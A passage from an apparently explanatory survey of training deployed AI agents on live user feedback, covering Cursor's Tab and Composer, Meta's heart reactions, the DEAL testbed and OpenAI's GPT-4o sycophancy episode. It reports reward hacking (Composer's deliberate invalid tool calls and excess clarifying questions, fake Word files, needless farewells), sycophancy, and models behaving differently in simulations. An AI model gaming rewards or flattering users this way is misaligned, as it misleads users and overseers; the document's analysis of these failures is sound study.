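| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

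Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but did worse than rewriting from scratch on the complex ones. The researchers suggest that complaints teach a model to guess unstated wishes, which can make it follow detailed instructions less closely. Much of the improvement in Mistral's scores came from copying a stronger model, since random answers also helped.

Jin and colleagues report much better results. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise its answers in response to users' comments, then used DPO to train it to prefer each revision to the original. The training prompts also included a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. For comparison, they trained the same model on answers it had rewritten without seeing the comments.

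| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites using the comments | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

For the first column, a judge model compared the answers on later conversations, considering what each user seemed to like. The other two columns show general tests of how well a model answers requests. On these, the comments added only 0.5 and 1.2 points over rewriting from scratch. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the general improvement in the second study came from the training method, and the comments mainly helped the model suit particular users.

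The remaining difference probably has several causes. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that a separate reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without filtering, their gains were only 2.5 to 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues did not filter this way, and their automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback in a fully hand-labelled set. Their rewriting model was also much stronger than the models they trained, so a complaint could improve its rewrites less. Jin and colleagues also used DPO, which gave them better results than training the model to copy the revisions.

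Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated and pointed only to mistakes that human annotators had already confirmed, so they were more reliable than real users would be.

Judging answers without seeing the user's comment may also hide some of the benefit of using it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise answers with and without a real user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% with it and 26% without it. In cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, a judge that saw the original request but not the comment preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

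The check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human labels on this real data. It agreed well on errors the researchers had planted, where the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% and 80.9% of cases. The bias may explain why a reward model in Liu and colleagues' study rarely preferred answers written with the complaint. It explains the WildBench losses less well, because those requests were new and had no complaint to address.

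*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to about 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points across four models, but the model that gained most also lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding requests. Users' messages can therefore improve a model without anyone labelling them, though the gains are usually modest.

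### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues took one signal from selection to a live test. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a message by holding a finger on it. The researchers first checked whether hearts were related to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. An increase of 10 percentage points in the rate at which a user left hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

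The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, among other things, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because friendly users might be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. On later conversations, the model scored the message with a heart higher than the one without in about 85% of pairs.

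To test whether these scores could predict the effect of a new chatbot, they scored ten earlier versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts those versions had produced in live tests. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so this result doesn't show that the scores stay accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

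Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, they assigned users to a version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
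|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The percentages in the first row are relative. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The estimate for the smaller weight is much less certain, with a range of about 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent although one user can send many.

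The model had learned to say goodbye because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its farewell each time the user replied. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

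Hearts mostly measured tone. The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues considered the smaller weight a healthy balance, but at that weight the helpfulness score had already fallen by about 4%. They reported the effect on hearts but not on whether users came back, so it is unclear whether people were more satisfied in the long run.

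### What old logs can't show

Logged feedback covers only what the old agent did. Suppose the old coding agent nearly always edits format_phone and never looks for other callers first. Its log may show that users often undo the edit, but it contains no reactions to the better approach of looking for callers first.

If the old agent sometimes took the better action, a developer can give those cases more weight. The usual estimate of a new agent's average result is

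average of r · π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where r is the logged result and the two probabilities are those of the logged action under the new and old agents. If the old agent searched for other callers 10% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, each logged search counts six times. If the old agent never searched, there is nothing to reweight.

Long runs make this much less reliable, because the ratios multiply. If the new agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 50-turn run, that run gets a weight of about 117. The old agent's probabilities may also be unavailable. WildChat doesn't include them, so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without the correction and acknowledge that their objective is biased.

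A reward model partly solves this problem because it can score new answers that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues used theirs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Training on answers collected once beforehand raised the trained model's average benchmark score only from 58.1 to 58.6, while generating fresh answers throughout training raised it to 62.6. The second method also compared eight answers per prompt instead of four. However, the reward model's scores are still guesses when the behaviour is unlike anything in the log.

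Comparing logs from two versions can mislead if users choose their version, because the new one may attract enthusiasts or people with harder tasks. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a clear difference in the signal must come from the version. Developers should assign each user to one version rather than assign each message separately, because an early bad experience can change how somebody behaves later. They can also assign a small share of low-risk tasks to a version that searches before editing, which adds the missing action to the log.

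Detecting a change in a rare signal takes a very large test. If users heart 0.1% of messages, a developer needs about 1.6 million messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase. If users correct the AI in 46% of prompts, fewer than 2,000 for each version are enough to detect a 10% relative fall. Both estimates assume that messages are independent, which they aren't in real use, so real tests need more.

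Random assignment shows that a version changed the signal, but not that it did better work. For example, a more cheerful chatbot may get more hearts because its satisfied users are more likely to leave one, even if no more users are satisfied.

### Accepting or rejecting a signal

A developer can decide whether to train on a signal as follows:

1. Write down the outcome that the signal should represent and what else could produce it. An accepted patch should mean that the bug is fixed and nothing else broke, but it could also mean that nobody checked.
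2. Count how often the signal appears for each type of task and user. If it hardly ever appears for an important type of task, don't use it there.
3. Have people judge a random sample of runs without seeing the signal, and include runs that drew no reaction. Good runs should get clearly better signals than bad ones within each type of task. Check correct refusals separately, and correct or remove those labels if users punish them.
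4. Compare the signal with a slower result that matters more, such as whether the patch is still working a month later. If past versions were tested on randomly assigned users, check whether the signal favoured the versions that did better on that result.
5. Train versions with a weight of zero, a small weight and a larger one, and assign users to them at random. Decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable on measures outside the reward, and read some of the runs to look for new habits.
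6. Use the largest weight that stays within those limits. If even the small weight exceeds them, keep the signal out of training and use it only to find runs that people should review.

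## Updating a deployed agent from its use

A developer with a usable signal can collect it for months and train once, or train in small steps while people keep using the agent. Small steps turn deployment into a cycle:

1. Serve a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights, to users.
2. Record its runs and the users' reactions, and note which checkpoint produced each run.
3. Convert the reactions into rewards.
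4. Update the weights.
5. Run regression tests, which check whether the new checkpoint can still do what the old one could.
6. Release the new checkpoint if it passes. Otherwise, discard it and keep serving the old one.

In the common objective, the situations and actions both come from the agent's real sessions, and the weight w comes from the users' reactions.

### Why the cycle has to be fast

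Policy-gradient training requires actions sampled from the current model. After one update, the logged actions come from the previous version, so they no longer meet this requirement.

Suppose a coding agent asks a clarifying question in 5% of its runs, and its users would be happiest with 15%. In the logs, runs with a question went better, so the first update raises the rate to 15%. A second update on the same logs raises it again, although users no longer want more questions. Reweighting the logs to correct for this is unreliable for long runs, so it is usually better to release the new checkpoint quickly and collect new reactions.

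*AIGQ* (2026) provides some evidence from a simpler system that frequent updates help. In a ten-day test with real users, a model that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao's homepage had consistently higher click-through rates with daily reinforcement learning than without it. The reward was itself based on clicks. The test also compared daily updates only with no updates, so it doesn't show whether hourly updates would do better.

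Fast updates also have a drawback, because each cycle can learn only from feedback that arrives before it ends. In the phone-number example, the developer accepts the patch and undoes it the next morning. A cycle of a few hours would already have trained on the acceptance as a success. By the time the complaint arrives, it concerns a checkpoint several versions old.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, is the best-documented production case of live training. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that the editor had become Grok Build. The company's two accounts of live training predate both changes, and the later one dates from March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

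The earlier account, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, is about Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Tab makes one suggestion at a time instead of working through a task, so it is a simple example of the method.

Unwanted suggestions distract people, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. One solution is to add a filter. GitHub Copilot had one in 2022, a small statistical model that scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using these rewards:

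- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing.

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts its suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The policy with the highest average reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a reward of A for an acceptance and −B for a rejection, the threshold is B / (A + B), so a developer who wanted a threshold of 10% could use 0.9 for an acceptance and −0.1 for a rejection.

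Training only has to make suggestions rarer in situations where users usually reject them, so the model never has to output p. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, perhaps because the simple version would favour tiny, safe edits.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so nearly all of the benefit would be fewer interruptions.

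### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours, short enough for several releases a day. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor releases the new checkpoint only if it shows no significant regression on a set of tests that includes CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of software tasks.

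The main reason to train on live sessions is that users are much harder to simulate than computers. A developer can copy a codebase and its tools quite faithfully, but not the person who gives the instructions and decides whether the result is good enough.

The signal is noisy even when the data is fresh, so each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues also warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, as with the clarifying questions above.

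In a randomised comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or error ranges, which matter for effects this small. The first two measures are also probably similar to what the reward measured, so the test shows that training improved the signals it targeted, but not necessarily that the code got better.

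A five-hour update cycle works because most of Composer's users react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work on longer background tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Reactions would then be fewer and arrive later, but each would be more informative because it would cover a finished piece of work.

### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer's training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The flaw is easy to overlook because a malformed call looks like a technical fault.

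Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt discarded because of a broken tool call counts as 0. Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly, because as it makes failed genuine attempts less likely, some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

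The second problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until that share stabilised.

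Tab's reward is also 0 for doing nothing and can be negative for acting. This was intentional, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. A user who asks Composer to fix a bug loses much more if it doesn't try. The reward for inaction has to reflect the harm to the user, which is rarely zero for an agent.

### Whether real users stop the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain an error. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where it earns a higher score. Real users want their work done and will react badly if it isn't, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw that developers can fix.

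This argument is partly right. Federico Cassano of Cursor, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, says that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Live training removes that gap between simulation and production. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used for a later model, Composer 2.5. However, Cursor could report the hacking only because someone had caught it, so simulations are less vulnerable than the argument suggests.

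Cursor's two cases fit the argument badly. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users whose tasks failed, but the software discarded those examples, so their annoyance did not affect the reward. The company credits its monitoring of the edit rate for catching the problem with the questions. In both cases, developers fixed the problem after looking at something other than the reward.

Users can also reward the wrong behaviour, as they did with the farewells from Meta's chatbot. They can miss faults too, such as security holes in code they commit without reading closely.

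Jackson and colleagues state that their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but a reward that did so would leave nothing to hack. Their argument is convincing for failures that users notice, react to quickly, and can register in the reward. For other failures, live training needs the same independent checks as training in a simulation.

### A score and a correction from the next message

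Cursor's rewards are numbers, but a user's reply often contains advice as well. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both numerical rewards and advice to train the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own device. After each action, the system processes what comes next, which may be a message from the user or the output of a tool.

A judge model reads the action and what followed, then rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority rating becomes the score. The judge also checks whether the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", and condenses any it finds into a short hint. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so it produces no hint.

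The hint enters training through self-distillation, as the extra information in the teacher's prompt. The total loss for each token is the GRPO loss, which uses the score, plus the distillation loss:

L = L_score + L_hint

The two parts complement each other. Every judged turn has a score, but the score is a single number for the whole turn. Hints are available for fewer turns but give guidance on each token.

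A poor hint can make the teacher's probabilities so different from the student's that training becomes unstable. The system therefore compares several candidate hints. At each position in the response, it counts how many of the model's four most likely tokens remain in the top four once the hint is in the prompt, and it picks the hint with the largest total. In the experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model took 12.5 sessions to satisfy its users with this method, compared with 16.1 when hints were chosen at random, although the method could favour bland hints that change nothing.

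Serving, judging and training run separately, so users don't wait for an update. In the tests with personal agents, the system ran a training step after every 16 samples.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the users in those tests. One was a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-generated, one a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and one a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None stated their preference in the opening message. The table shows how many sessions a 4-billion-parameter model needed before its first response suited the user in three sessions in a row.

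| Method | Three users share one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and correction | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Correction only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both signals clearly beat using either alone. The advantage over stored memories is less certain, because it disappears when each user has a separate model. Sharing a model may have helped because the three users' preferences were compatible. A shared model couldn't give two users opposite styles for the same task unless the prompt identified the user.

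The preferences were also very simple. The grading only had to reach 100 tokens, and the teacher's comments only had to contain warm phrases such as "well done!". Learning them provides little evidence about whether the system could learn a company's refund rules, or about how a real person reacts when an agent's habits change from one day to the next.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports some evidence that a second cycle is worthwhile. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on old logs, put to work on new tasks, and then trained again on reactions to its own responses. It improved after both rounds of training, as did the alternatives it was compared with, but the users were simulated here too.

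### One attempt and one comment

In a training environment, an agent can attempt a task eight times and learn which attempts went best. A user who asks a deployed agent for a spreadsheet gets only one and may not comment on it. A comment may explain what was wrong, but the agent doesn't get to test whether a different approach would have worked.

Tan, Li and colleagues built the DEAL testbed in November 2026 to study this problem (*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*). It has two streams of tasks. One has 1,800 research tasks based on 252 papers and their code, such as checking a paper's claims against its data. The other has 2,000 office tasks based on company files. Tasks in the same stream share materials and skills, so experience from one task can help with the next.

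The agent gets one attempt at each task, then receives a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. The user is again simulated, this time by a 31-billion-parameter model that grades the work against a hidden rubric.

Even in this controlled setting, the office agent could save plain text under a Word file's extension and still get partial credit for the content. As it learned to exploit this during training, its reward collapsed after 40 steps. A check that gives zero to missing or malformed files kept training stable.

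### Self-Rewarded Exploration

The simplest way to learn from one attempt is to raise or lower its probability according to its score. Tan and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a form of reinforcement learning that needs only one attempt per task. They also developed Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), which practises the task again after the user has left:

1. Save a copy of the workspace before the live attempt.
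2. Deliver the result and collect the user's score and comment.
3. Have a frozen copy of the original model write a rubric, based on the task, the live attempt and the feedback.
4. When the hardware is free, let the agent make seven more attempts in separate copies of the workspace. It doesn't see the feedback.
5. Have the frozen copy grade each of the seven against the rubric three times, and take the median.
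6. Update the agent with GRPO on these seven attempts.

The live attempt stays out of the group in step 6 because the model tends to grade its own work more generously than the user does, so the user's score would look low beside the model's seven inflated ones. In a sample of 100 tasks, mixing the two kinds of score would have given a negative weight to 29 of the 54 live attempts that deserved a clearly positive one.

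More attempts help only if the model can tell which of them are good. Tan and colleagues make this precise for the case where the model picks the attempt with the highest grade. Extra attempts are sure to beat a single one, on average, if

C₁ − C_K > 2ε

- C_K is the average gap between the best possible result and the best of K attempts, and C₁ is the same gap for a single attempt.
- ε is the largest error in any grade, after removing the error that all K attempts have in common.

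If each grade is off by at most ε, the attempt with the top grade is at most 2ε worse than the best attempt. The gap is largest when the top-graded attempt's grade is ε too high and the best attempt's is ε too low. Adding 20 points to every grade does no harm, because the order stays the same.

In the sample of 100 research tasks, the average attempt scored 29.9 out of 100 and the best of seven scored 60.1, a difference of about 30 points. Choosing the attempt with the highest grade is therefore guaranteed to improve on the average if no grade is off by more than 15 points. The attempts chosen this way scored 50.2 on average, so grading errors reduced the gain by about 10 points, or by 16 when the rubric didn't include the user's feedback.

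SRE instead raises the probability of attempts with good grades and lowers that of the others, rather than selecting one attempt. The researchers prove a similar limit on how far grading errors can distort a simplified version of this update, but the proof doesn't cover the full method.

### Gains over a frozen agent

The main experiments used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that users could run themselves. In the table, "During use" is the average score change over the whole stream compared with a frozen agent, and "New tasks" is the final agent's score on 200 tasks outside the stream. CASCADE stores successful cases and retrieves similar ones, while EvoSkill turns feedback into written instructions called skills. Both leave the weights unchanged.

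| Method | Research, during use | Research, new tasks | Office, during use | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE came first in every column, though its lead over stored cases on new office tasks was only about a point. REINFORCE++ produced a better office agent by the end, but on average users would have seen no benefit while it was learning.

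The gains on research tasks don't depend much on one lucky run, since a second run with the tasks in a different order reached 40.7. SRE also didn't noticeably harm the model's general abilities. The model's average over seven tests of maths, knowledge, coding and instruction-following was 52.9 both before and after training on the office tasks. Dong and colleagues likewise found that training on a model's own responses preserved its other skills better than off-policy training did.

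Other results complicate the case for SRE. With only three or five extra attempts per task, the agent scored 33.9 and 36.5 on new research tasks, slightly worse than with REINFORCE++. When the rubric came from the task description alone, without user feedback, seven attempts still raised the score from 21.3 to 37.4, and user feedback added about 4 points to that. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising realistic tasks and grading the results, which a developer could also do before release.

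The score hardly moved in the first 100 tasks, then rose to 28.1 after 200 and 34.6 after 500. A single user doing ten tasks a day would wait about a month of working days for the first clear improvement. Pooling feedback from many users would be faster but would make the result less personal.

Training with SRE on the research stream took 24 hours on eight H200 processors, only a third longer than the 18 hours for REINFORCE++. Giving REINFORCE++ twice as many updates to make up the difference raised its score only to 38.4. A harder constraint is that SRE has to restore the original situation before each attempt. This is easy when it only requires copying a folder, but impossible once the agent has emailed a customer.

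Tan and colleagues also tested an agent that received misleading comments on 80% of its tasks. After 320 tasks it scored 29.0, still above the 28.2 it reached with no feedback. However, the numerical scores stayed correct in that test, and DEAL's simulated user reviewed every task against a detailed rubric, which real users seldom do.

### Weights, memories and skills

Stored skills did poorly in DEAL partly because the small models barely used them. In a separate test on research tasks, Tan and colleagues gave two models access to skill files and counted how often each model opened one. Qwen3.5-9B opened one in at most 0.5% of runs, even when a stronger model had written the files, and its score rose only from 56.0 without skills to about 57 with them. The much larger GLM-5.2 opened its own skill files in 80% of runs, and its score rose from 81.1 to 87.5.

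When GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B received the same written skill on 83 tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 91.4 and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 63.0. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B had the right guidance for auditing a benchmark but met only 2 of the 11 criteria. Updating the weights may therefore matter most for small models, which can't make good use of written advice.

The agent may also retrieve the wrong memory. In one DEAL task, the agent had to check a paper's statistics. It retrieved a successful run on the same paper, but that run had compared the paper's data pipeline with its code, so it didn't help with the arithmetic.

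In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent with one memory for all tasks scored 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent with no memory. Keeping a separate memory for each kind of task raised the score to 0.816. Before storing a proposed skill, the system also checks that it improves results on private tests for its own kind of task without worsening results on earlier kinds, much like the regression tests for a new checkpoint.

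One large advantage of storing experience as text is that it can still be used after the model is replaced. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), experience stored by one frozen agent also helped another, in both directions between the models tested. Weight updates are specific to one model, so a company that replaces its base model every few months has to repeat the training, though it can reuse the logs if they still resemble the new model's behavior.

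A developer can both train an agent and let it store information. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent did best with both, and they suggest that training can teach an agent to make better use of what it has stored.

### Proposing changes for people to review

Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, also learns from production use, but its loop ends with a proposed change. In the procedure Microsoft described in November 2026, automatic evaluators score live runs, for example on whether the agent chose the right tool or claimed to have done something the tool output doesn't support.

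When the scores drop, the team first rules out causes other than the agent. A tool may be down, users may have started asking for something new, or someone may have changed the evaluator, which can lower scores even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. If the agent seems to be the cause, the software samples a varied set of recent runs, removes private content, and passes them to people who review the labels.

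An optimiser then searches for better instructions, skills or tool descriptions, or for a different model. The best version becomes a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer reads before accepting. The change must also pass regression tests on tasks that the optimiser didn't use.

This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, although Microsoft Foundry also has training options. Those options and the optimiser were still in preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

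For the phone-number bug, Foundry's optimiser might propose the instruction "search for other callers before changing a shared function". An engineer could see that this was sensible, narrow it if it slowed the agent down, or delete it later without changing anything else. Cursor's cycle might teach Composer the same habit across millions of sessions without anyone writing it down. But nobody could read the habit in the new weights, and if the same update also taught the agent to ask needless questions, Cursor could only discover this from the agent's behaviour.

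## Risks of training on live feedback

Live training makes an agent more likely to do whatever its users approve of. Users usually approve of what helps them, but they sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. If the reward measures only approval, training reinforces those answers as well as the helpful ones.

### When approval and benefit differ

The most familiar example is sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it as inappropriate agreement: endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, gives a likely mechanism. When labels reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing.

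Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users let the AI make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

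The researchers examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the pattern was similar across topics. Users may not have liked the risky part itself, since each vote covers a whole conversation and the conversations differed in other ways. But a developer who trained on these votes would still be rewarding risky conversations more than ordinary ones.

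Delaying ratings to give users time to change their minds would only partly help. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and said in the same conversation that they regretted sending them. But most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held that belief, so a delayed rating would also count them as satisfied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a live product becoming more sycophantic, which followed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

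OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

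An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a user has a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on the vote-based reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If votes make up a share v of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

(1 − v)(0.8 − 0.5) − v(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3 − 0.8v

The honest answer earns more than flattery as long as v is below 37.5%. A change that raises v from 20% to 30% does no visible harm, and neither does another that raises it from 25% to 35%. Together, though, the two changes could raise v from 20% to 40%, and flattery would then earn more.

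Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions in real use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and none of the deployment tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

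The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs votes were also part of the training reward, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the model had become more useful, as was the case with Cursor's test of Composer. The testers' doubts, by contrast, were based on judgements that the training hadn't optimised for.

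OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is plausible but not established that the votes were the main cause.

In the first statement, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the second, it said it would treat behaviour problems, such as problems with deception, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

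A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The offline test probably resembles the training reward, so the drop in real conversations is better evidence, although that measurement was preliminary.

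In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses to people in distress that fell short of the company's standards.

### How much users' votes favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether human preferences favour agreement with the user. They took three datasets in which people had chosen between answers, and had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column gives this gap for invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

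| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This is true on average. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of cases in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment.

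The details are less reassuring for live training. In Chatbot Arena, the only one of the three datasets with votes from real users, the gap was much larger on invalid moral claims (23.4 points) than overall (8.6 points). It also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 points when a lot was. The careful annotators behind Community Alignment behaved differently, so results from paid annotators may understate the problem with users' votes.

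Rewarding a pleasant tone can also make a model less accurate. When Meta's developers rewarded heart reactions, their chatbot became more cheerful and learned to add needless farewells. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable (2025)*, training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs.

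Personal information in the prompt can increase sycophancy without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. A developer who sees sycophancy rise after an update should therefore test the same checkpoint with and without stored profiles before attributing the increase to training on user votes.

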